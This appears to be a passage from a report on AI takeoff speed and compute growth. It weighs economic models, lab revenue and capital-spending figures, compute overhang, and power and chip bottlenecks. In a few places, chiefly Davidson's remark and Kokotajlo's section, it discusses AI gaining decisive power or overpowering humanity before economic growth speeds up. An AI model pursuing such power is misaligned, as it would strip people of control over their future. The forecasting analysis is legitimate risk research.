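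Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what the difference between humans and chimpanzees implies for AI. Human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains but have had a vastly greater effect on the world, which looks like evidence for sudden jumps in ability. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science or build industries, whereas engineers will try to make every generation of AI useful. Yudkowsky considers this beside the point because a few genetic changes to an ape brain produced an ability that extended to nuclear engineering. Designs with that property therefore exist, and AI developers might find one before weaker systems had spread through the economy.

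Economic data are so far consistent with both Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth and, as of June 2026, reported no decisive evidence of a takeoff. Yudkowsky would expect no such evidence until the takeoff itself, and Christiano, who thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive in the 2030s, would expect none yet.

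### When AI output outgrows everything else

Even gradual progress in AI might not produce a four-year doubling of world output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that the AI-driven part of the economy could grow very quickly for years while remaining too small to noticeably affect the total. By the time its growth showed up in world output, it might be about to take over.

Christiano's reply gives a simple test. Suppose total output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as humans do, since the total then goes from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years earlier, AI produced about 1% as much as humans, so the total was only 1.01 times human output. Once ordinary growth in human output is included, the total doubled over those four years, before the first one-year doubling began, so the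 takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as humans. The total has then grown only about 50% in the previous four years, not counting growth in human output, so the takeoff counts as fast.

By this test, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, though mostly for cases close to the boundary. He guessed that AI's economic output was already growing more than 3× a year but expected that growth to slow. People and AI often produce more together than separately, so the supply of human work would limit growth, and factories and computers take time to build. Investment would also become harder to multiply once it reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

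He thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would bring in before it became transformative. If it brought in tens of trillions of dollars, takeoff would very likely be slow, and that revenue could pay for chips. With only tens or hundreds of billions, the speed of takeoff would depend on how highly investors valued AI's prospects, because they would be financing the compute in the hope of future output.

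### What automation does to chips and output in Davidson's simulation

The Full Takeoff Model, the simulation in Davidson's Open Philanthropy report, calculates how AI affects economic output and how output affects compute. According to his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, automation attracts more investment in training and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. This feedback cuts his best guess for the length of takeoff from about 12 years to five.

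Automation raises output in two ways. Suppose AI takes over a fraction x of all tasks. People can then concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human labor, and output rises by at least that factor if AI matches what humans used to produce. Developers can also run many more AI workers than there were people doing the automated tasks. How much that adds depends on how badly the tasks left to humans hold everything else back. Using the same substitution parameter ρ as in the debate over research bottlenecks, the largest possible gain is

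output multiplier = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ).

Davidson guesses that ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks would therefore multiply output by 1.25 to about 2, and automating half would multiply it by 2 to 8. The full simulation adds another limit, because machines and equipment do some of the work. Davidson guesses that even unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task could raise world output only about sixfold without more physical capital.

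In the simulation, growth in spending on the largest training run rises one for one with GWP growth. If GWP growth rises from 3% to 7%, that spending grows 4 percentage points faster. This effect is small for most of the takeoff. Spending jumps more when investors "wake up", which Davidson assumes happens once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. He acknowledges that he doesn't model investors' incentives and that the assumed change in spending is crude.

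Chip research responds much more strongly to AI than world output does. Davidson's fit to historical data implies that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. With human researchers alone, if annual spending growth jumped from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach 10% annual growth. AI researchers could add effort much faster. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI could speed up hardware research about 100-fold without more physical capital, compared with the sixfold limit on world output.

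The table uses his median doubling times at various points before AI can automate all cognitive tasks. The last two columns show how fast compute purchases would grow if they stayed a fixed share of GWP, and how many OOMs of that growth come from GWP.

| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar doubles every | GWP doubles every | Compute growth a year | Part from GWP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
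| 10 | 3.1 years | 21.1 years | 1.3× | 13% |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 8.4 years | 1.4× | 24% |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years | 2.4× | 33% |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.7 years | 27× | 30% |

Growth in gross world product (GWP) never accounts for more than about a third of compute growth. If GWP grew only 3% in the final year, better chips would still make compute grow about 10×. If chips improved only as slowly as they had ten years before full automation, the economic boom would make compute grow only 3.4×. These figures are rough because Davidson calculated the median for each quantity separately, so the medians together may not describe any single run.

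Davidson notes that the GWP figures are also too high because the simulation has no delay between developing AI and deploying it. He expects shorter delays in chip production and AI research than in most industries, since they don't deal directly with the public and face less regulation and distrust. Including these delays would therefore slow the growth of world output more than the growth of chip production. He thinks AI might become able to overpower humanity before it actually adds $10 trillion a year to world output.

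In Davidson's account, AI causes most of the acceleration, mainly by transforming chip design and manufacturing rather than by enlarging the whole economy. Some chip progress does depend on total output, because faster economic growth pays for more research equipment. But once AI had transformed the chip industry, compute could grow very quickly even if AI had barely affected farming, health care or retail.

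The growth rates of FLOP per dollar and gross world product (GWP) are already less balanced than in the simulation. FLOP per dollar now doubles every 1.7 years, faster than in the simulation five years before full automation. GWP grows 3% a year and so doubles every 23 years, which is slower than in the simulation ten years before full automation.

An older rough estimate in the slides doesn't depend on faster compute growth. Davidson estimated that over the preceding decade, higher spending had added about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year to effective training compute, cheaper chips 0.1 and better algorithms 0.4. During takeoff, he expected them to add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8, respectively. Effective compute would grow faster, but growth in training compute would slow slightly, from about 4× a year to 3.2×.

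### Investment that comes before the output

Davidson chose when investors would recognize AI's economic potential. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates investment within a model of the world economy. A hypothetical planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximize the value of households' consumption over time. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many digital workers can do them. The digital workers' output funds consumption and more investment.

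In the model, investment in compute can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025. Economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%, while AI is automating the economy. The investment comes before the faster growth, because automating work sooner is worth so much that the planner moves money out of conventional capital and into chip factories and data centers while AI still produces little.

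GATE therefore supports only part of the view that the economy drives compute growth. The prospect of a larger economy justifies the spending, but the existing economy has to pay for it. Compute can grow rapidly before output does if investors are confident enough. Less confident investors may wait for revenue, in which case compute would follow output more closely. The model can also include investors' uncertainty about how much compute is needed for automation, which can limit large upfront investments.

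The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), also makes rapid expansion expensive. Chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, and suppliers of specialized equipment and materials can't expand quickly. Let x be the amount of compute added in a year, relative to the existing stock and multiplied by a constant that sets the strength of the bottleneck. The cost of each unit, relative to its normal price, is then

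((1 + x)^χ − 1)/(χx).

The paper uses values of χ above 2, so costs rise faster than the square of the expansion. For example, if χ = 3 and the constant is 1, doubling the stock in a year costs 2.3 times the normal price per unit. Adding four times the existing stock costs 10.3 times the normal price, so four times as many chips cost nearly 18 times as much in total. A sudden rise in the share of GWP spent on compute would therefore reduce how much each dollar bought. In the model, 30% of the stock also wears out or becomes obsolete each year and needs replacing.

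Even with those costs, GATE's default results are unrealistic. The planner immediately puts about 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into developing AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. These figures are so high mainly because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of that. In the default scenario, world output grows 23% in 2027, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast discussion of the model.

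Conventional forecasts are far lower than GATE's. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists GATE's effect as 30 percentage points of extra growth, compared with 0.25 to 0.6 points in an OECD paper and 0.29 in one from the European Central Bank. GATE assumes that AI can eventually do any task given enough compute, and that software can replace workers even in jobs that would need a robot. Epoch AI recommends treating the results as a description of how investment, automation and growth interact, not as precise predictions.

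The 10% figure still helps show how long compute could grow faster than the economy. If the share spent on compute started at its early-2025 level and GWP and chips kept growing at their present rates, a 50-fold rise in the share could sustain compute growth of 2.5× a year for about eight years, 5× for a little over three, or 10× for about two. After that, compute would grow only 1.5× a year unless output or chip progress had sped up. The case that faster economic growth would drive compute growth is therefore much stronger for a long boom in compute than for the start of one.

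### Factories that build factories

Other researchers have asked how fast physical production could grow if AI and robots replaced workers. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), made the most detailed recent estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder assumes that AI can already do all human work but that no other technology improves. Today there is little point in building many more factories, because there would be nobody to staff them. If factories could also produce their own workers, most of the economy's output could go into building more factories.

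The calculation in the first part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American records of what every industry buys from every other, and of the equipment and buildings each one needs. Let **x** be the list of every industry's output. With nothing left over for consumption,

**x** = A**x** + D**x** + gB**x**.

A**x** is what industries use up while producing, such as the steel in a car. D**x** replaces worn-out capital. B**x** is all the capital the industries need, so growing at rate g takes gB**x** of new capital each year. The largest g that satisfies the equation is the fastest the economy can grow by copying itself. These are the results when factories run around the clock, adding one cost at a time:

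| Costs included | Growth rate a year | Output doubles every |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labor | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Scarcer minerals and cleaner energy | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Time to build factories and install equipment | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Ordinary consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Binder notes that a doubling time of about a year agrees with earlier work that assumes full automation, including a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the industrial explosion for Forethought. These estimates depend mostly on that assumption. Binder argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen.

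Today's economy can't start growing at these rates immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. A simplified model in Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how long the change might take. Suppose a group of investors puts a fraction f of existing output Y into an automated sector whose capital K grows at rate g. Then

dK/dt = gK + fY.

The automated sector matches the old economy's output after (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/f) years, where g is the automated sector's annual growth rate, κ is the capital needed per unit of yearly output, and f is the share of output invested in the sector. This takes about five years if 13% of output is invested. Investing only 0.1% increases the time to only about 12 years, because f is inside the logarithm.

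The industry-by-industry version produces a similar result. Machinery and metal production double within months, but electricity takes much longer because it is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital. If existing equipment runs as much as it does now, electricity output doubles after 4.3 years and again 1.9 years later. If everything runs around the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years. If half of output goes to consumption and new capital takes six months to start working, the first doubling again takes 4.3 years.

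Electricity's first doubling takes longer than the whole takeoff in the median run of Davidson's simulation, and Binder starts counting only when AI can do all human work. An industrial explosion of this kind would therefore come too late to fund the compute that got AI to that point. Binder expects some of the shift toward automation and capital goods to happen earlier, which would shorten the transition, but the model doesn't include this.

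An industrial explosion also wouldn't need an exceptional amount of compute. In the fastest-growing version of Binder's economy, data centers make up only 0.5% of output, while machinery rises from 1.1% to 17%. This result depends on an estimate that a machine needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second to match a human brain, which is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

To compare the output forecasts, the table shows how fast compute would grow under each if it kept a fixed share of output and chips improved 1.49× a year. Binder measures physical output instead of GWP, so its rows assume that chip production grows at the same rate as everything else. The last row comes from Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, in which industries stop using methods designed around human workers.

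| Forecast | Output doubles every | Compute growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present growth | 23 years | 1.5× |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | 4 years | 1.8× |
| Binder, ordinary consumption | 2.2 years | 2.1× |
| GATE, fastest growth | 1.5 years | 2.4× |
| Binder, everything reinvested | 1.2 years | 2.7× |
| Binder, better production methods | 4 to 8 months | 4× to 11× |

Only the last row reaches 5× a year, the rate at which training compute already grows, and it requires full automation with everything reinvested. If AI compute began growing 10× or 100× a year while world output still grew a few percent, growth in output couldn't be the reason. Either chips would have to be improving much faster, perhaps because AI had sped up their design and manufacture, or buyers would have to be spending a rapidly growing share of world income on them.

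## The view that compute growth runs ahead of the economy

Buyers can spend much more on chips long before AI has enlarged the economy, as long as investors expect it to. A developer can also acquire existing chips by outbidding their current users. On this view, compute could grow far faster than it does now while world output kept growing about 3% a year.

Both things have happened on a smaller scale. Chip sales surged in 2023 while world output grew at its ordinary pace. This is the clearest recent case of compute growth speeding up, and it happened because ChatGPT changed what investors expected to earn. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, along with part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic probably had a little over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Colossus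 1 alone could have increased its compute by up to 30% without anyone making another chip.

### Kokotajlo's case against measuring takeoff by GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argues in *Why AI Takeover Might Happen Before GDP Accelerates* that gross world product (GWP) is a poor guide to when takeoff happens or how fast it is. He reasons that faster GWP growth would be a delayed effect of advances in AI, because other candidates such as fusion power and space mining are unlikely to cause it within 20 years.

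Kokotajlo cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Both that point and faster economic growth would come some time after AI gains certain abilities, but he sees no reason to expect the two sets of abilities to arrive together or the delays to match. Speeding up the economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established companies, which could take years, while a political takeover might be quicker. New abilities also tend to appear first in systems that are very expensive to run. An AI that costs a million dollars a day might be worth it to a political faction but couldn't replace many workers.

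In one of his scenarios, a government joins with a leading technology company and requisitions all the major computing centers in the country. They scale up existing designs to produce a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. Under Christiano's test, that would count as a slow takeoff, even though the AI had already gained decisive power. In the reverse case, AI products take years to deploy, and GWP growth jumps from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. This would count as a fast takeoff, even if everyone had watched AI improve for years.

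Kokotajlo also points out that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while GWP growth took off only around 1850. Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, then 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even the slower rate, sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000, would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times, while the usual estimates are that the world's population grew nearer 50 times over that period. Kokotajlo conceded that the history supported him less than he had thought. Christiano also expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, which would give them time to speed up the economy before much better AI arrived.

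The general argument holds even without the historical example. Economic output is a lagging indicator, and a government or company that controls enough chips doesn't need to wait for it to rise. But the requisition scenario requires that the chips already exist, so someone must have paid for them.

### Whether scaling has outpaced the value of AI

The training compute of the top language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI. World output has grown far more slowly over the same years. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). By these figures, scaling has far outpaced the economic value that AI produces.

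The IMF credits AI with keeping growth above 3% in a year of war and expensive oil, but the boost comes from building data centers and making hardware, not from work that AI does. Taiwan, which makes much of that hardware, is on course to grow 10.7% in 2026, according to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026). The same report notes that the investment is coming before any widespread improvement in productivity. Whether one will follow "remains to be seen", the IMF says in Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026). So for now, AI-driven output is not paying for compute.

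AI companies' revenue, however, has grown faster than training costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. That averages a little over 4× a year, compared with 5× for training compute and 3.5× for training costs. Costs are the fairer comparison because they are in dollars, like revenue, and take falling chip prices into account.

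Growth has remained fast since then. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, up nearly 50% on the previous quarter, and Anthropic's was about $17 billion, up 47%, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Either rate, continued for a year, would multiply revenue nearly fivefold. In the spring, Todd had wondered whether Anthropic could keep growing 10× a year after overtaking OpenAI or would slow to OpenAI's pace. In the third quarter, the two companies grew at almost the same rate.

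The labs' revenue is still small next to the spending. Anthropic's annual run rate was $81 billion at the end of October and OpenAI was telling investors $50 billion, together 0.1% of GWP. The four largest cloud and internet companies plan to invest more than five times that total in 2026. If the two labs' revenue tripled every year while the four companies' capital spending kept growing 1.8× a year, revenue would catch up in about three and a half years, at $5.4 trillion a year, or over 4% of today's GWP. This comparison is strict, since data centers last for years and serve many other customers. Still, it suggests that AI can't earn back spending on this scale for long without showing up in GWP.

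### Who paid in 2025 and 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they plan to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four companies' capital spending | $410 billion | up to $740 billion |
| GWP | $118 trillion | $128 trillion |
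| Spending as a share of GWP | 0.35% | 0.58% |
| Growth of world output after inflation | 3.5% | 3.1% |

If spending's share of world output had stayed at its 2025 level, spending would have risen by about $33 billion instead of $330 billion. Spending growth of 1.8× and a 1.49× annual improvement in computing power per dollar together imply 2.7× growth in the computing power bought, close to the 2.5× that Epoch AI measures. The rising share of world output and better chips therefore account for nearly all of the growth. The match is approximate because some of the money buys other things. Amazon's $220 billion, for example, includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

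Until recently, these companies could pay for their capital spending out of their own profits, but they no longer can. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) includes a Reuters analysis of the same four companies and Oracle. In the first nine months of 2026, their capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion, while their cash from operations rose 29% to $542.9 billion. Free cash flow, which is the cash left after capital spending, went from a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier to a deficit of $14 billion. The companies freed up some of the cash by cutting share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, so they have little left to save there.

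If capital spending now grew only as fast as cash from operations, 29% a year, the computing power it bought would grow about 1.9× a year. Faster growth requires borrowing or selling shares, and analysts expect the companies to do a good deal of both. Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026) reports that analysts' forecasts for 2025 to 2027 have capital spending rising by $1.57 for every extra dollar of operating cash.

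Business Day's *Alphabet’s $6bn cash burn raises alarm for Big Tech* (2026) reported that Alphabet burned cash in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time on record. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, gives third-quarter free cash flow of −$9.1 billion at Alphabet, −$2.1 billion at Meta and −$33.5 billion at Amazon. It was Meta's first negative quarter since it went public in 2012. Only Microsoft's free cash flow was positive, at $18.6 billion. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta plans to sell $95 billion with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

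On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value, partly because of this spending, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, and 24/7 Wall St. calculated that chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Growth that depends on expected returns can stop when investors change their expectations, even if what AI can do stays the same.

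But investment hadn't stopped by late November. Anthropic went public after the early-November fall, and its market value reached $1.8 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026), or about 22 times its annual run rate. The share sale and a private placement were expected to bring in $84.6 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026), or two and a half times what the company earned in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Half of that falls due by the end of 2030, at more than $100 billion a year. Its current revenue couldn't cover those bills, so its investors are betting that revenue will grow.

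These two years therefore provide evidence that compute growth runs ahead of the economy, at least at the present rate. They provide less evidence about whether compute could grow much faster. The companies have used up their spare cash to keep purchases growing 2.5× a year, and going much faster would take far more outside money at a time when investors are wary.

### The ceiling on the labs' share

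Leading labs still have room to take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The total is probably still under half with xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta included. The rest goes to cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems such as those that choose what people see on Instagram.

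Let s be a lab's share now, f the yearly factor by which its compute grows, and w the factor for the world's stock. The share is multiplied by f/w every year, so it reaches 100% after

ln(1/s) / ln(f/w) years.

If training compute grows 5× a year and the stock grows 3.4×, close to its average since 2022, training that starts at 5% of the stock would use all of it in about eight years, and training that starts at 20% would do so in about four. If the stock grows 2.5× a year, as chip sales now do, it would take just over four years from 5% and just over two from 20%. The table also includes growth of 4× a year, the rate at which OpenAI's total compute has been growing.

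| Lab's growth | Stock's growth | Years from 1% | From 5% | From 20% | From 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5× | 3.4× | 11.9 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 5× | 2.5× | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 4× | 3× | 16.0 | 10.4 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 9.8 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

The starting share matters as much as the growth rates. A training run the size of Grok 4 uses less than 1% of the chips that were operating at the end of 2025, so a single run has plenty of room to grow. xAI's total was about 5% of the world's compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had up to 20%. But if the five leading developers together start with nearly half of it and each tries to grow 5× a year, they run out of room within a year or two. Growth would slow before then, because other users would pay more and more to keep their chips.

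Once the labs' share is high, their compute can grow only about as fast as total production. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would then have to more than double each year for compute to grow 4×, even with better chips. If chips improve 1.49× a year, spending would have to grow 2.7× a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, or 15% of today's GWP. Even very optimistic investors could not finance that growth for long unless the economy grew much faster.

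Epoch AI expects progress to continue after spending reaches its ceiling. Companies would still add chips every year, each dollar would buy more of them, and researchers could keep improving models with the compute they had.

### How a large stock allows a sudden jump

A compute overhang exists when there are far more chips in the world than developers are using for their largest training runs or for AI research. If AI becomes good enough to justify using the spare chips, developers can scale up immediately instead of waiting for factories to make more. The table shows how much computation various sets of chips could do in five months, assuming they ran at 40% of peak speed and could all work together.

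| Chips | H100-equivalents | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enough for Grok 4 | 100,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1× |
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1.5 million | 7.5 × 10²⁷ | 15× |
| All of OpenAI's, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 8.5 × 10²⁷ | 17× |
| All operating worldwide, end of 2025 | 16 million | 8 × 10²⁸ | 160× |

A 160-fold jump equals about three years of growth at 5× a year. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, it would raise ability by about 2.6 standard deviations, without any contribution from the economy or better algorithms. Such a run is a theoretical maximum, because the chips are of many kinds and are spread across hundreds of buildings without fast enough links between them. A single site allows a much smaller jump. In five months, Colossus 2 could supply only about twice the compute that the training trend implies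 for the largest run in November 2026.

AI research could expand more easily than a training run, since thousands of AI researchers can work on separate machines. But a lab's own chips limit that expansion. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025, so it could have roughly doubled its research compute by cutting off every customer and giving up nearly all its revenue. For a tenfold increase, a lab would have to take chips from others.

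Prices suggest that a lab with more capable AI could outbid almost any current user for chips. Todd estimates that one H100, which rents for about $2 an hour, can run about ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability. If future AI ran at the same speed and could do the work of a remote employee paid $50 an hour, that chip would produce $500 worth of labor an hour. Rents normally fall about 30% a year as chips improve, but in early 2026 they rose about 30%. There are few idle chips for a lab to rent cheaply, so the overhang consists mainly of chips that other people are using.

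### Whether more chips now would slow takeoff

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that building advanced AI sooner would probably make takeoff slower, because there would be less compute overhang. A year later, news that Altman hoped to raise up to $7 trillion for chip factories started an argument about whether the factories would undo that advantage.

Defenders of new chip factories argue that the factories would slow AI takeoff. Suppose people neglected AI for 20 years while the price of compute halved every two and a half years. The price would fall 256-fold, so computing power that costs $7 trillion now would cost $27 billion. Anyone who then discovered how to build powerful AI could scale it up almost overnight. If developers instead used every new chip as soon as it was made, AI would improve step by step and people could learn from its failures. Defenders add that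 AI chips are specialized for today's neural networks, so a very different and more dangerous design might not run well on them.

Opponents answer that OpenAI would have gone on improving its models without Altman's factories, and that the factories would have meant more chips were available when AI became able to do research. Chip factories also last for many years and can switch to whatever kind of chip sells. Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz argue that takeoff is more likely to be gradual if it starts soon, partly because the overhang is smaller now than it will be later. That is a reason to want takeoff to start while chips are scarce, so it doesn't support making chips plentiful.

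Part of the disagreement comes from conflating the world's total stock of compute with how much the leading labs could gain by taking over the part they don't yet use. Suppose they use 20% of the stock when takeoff starts. Taking over the rest would give them a fivefold increase, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM). If they already use 80%, they can gain only 0.1 OOM. At today's growth in effective compute, the difference equals about six months of progress. Using chips as soon as they exist removes this potential jump. But a larger stock also allows more AI researchers and more experiments from the start of takeoff, whatever share the labs have. On balance, the opponents seem right that building more chips speeds up takeoff, unless developers would otherwise have let a bigger unused stock build up.

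Long-lasting limits on training face a problem for the same reason. If governments capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP while chip production continued, the gap between permitted and possible runs would grow every year. The chips operating at the end of 2025 could already perform 800 times that much computation in five months. Anyone who broke the rule could then make a very large jump, so combining the cap with a limit on chips would leave less of an overhang.

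### Power, packaging, memory and building time

More spending can't immediately increase the number of working chips. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft was the only one of the four big companies to cut its 2026 spending plan in October, and it cut $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

The International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 projects that, under governments' stated policies, data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, a share equivalent to 44 gigawatts of continuous demand. The agency lists delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment among the limits on growth. Projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support.

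By a rough calculation, that limit would allow the world's compute to grow only 1.7× a year, well below the present 2.5×. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 supported about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so the 16 million operating worldwide would have needed about 18 gigawatts. Adding 44 gigawatts by 2030 would multiply AI's power supply by 3.5 over five years, or 1.28× a year. OpenAI's computing power has quadrupled each year while its electricity use has tripled, so its computing power per watt has risen by about a third a year. Multiplying the two annual rates gives 1.7×.

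The developers expect more growth than the agency projects. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI alone would already have capacity in 2027 equal to nearly a quarter of the worldwide increase that the agency projects for 2030. Either the projection is too low or many of the planned data centers will open late.

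Chip production also has bottlenecks. A packaging plant must join an AI processor to stacks of fast memory before anyone can use it, and the International Energy Agency reports shortages of both packaging and memory. When either is scarce, extra spending mostly raises its price. This benefits the owners of finished chips and gives labs that need compute quickly more reason to rent existing ones.

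For the next year or so, large sites already under construction could keep training compute growing on trend. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, according to Epoch AI. If the largest training run keeps growing 5× a year, it would need about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then, and Hyperion could complete a run of that size in just under seven months.

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build. At 5× a year, the largest training run grows almost 30-fold in that time, so companies have to start building a site when the runs it will hold are still far larger than any they have done. If investors decided to pay for much faster growth, the extra money could add little capacity at new gigawatt sites in the first two years. Until then, the increase would have to come from better chips in existing data centers and from chips taken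 from other users. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes an 18-month takeoff, in which AI would pass the best human experts before a gigawatt data center begun on the first day was finished.
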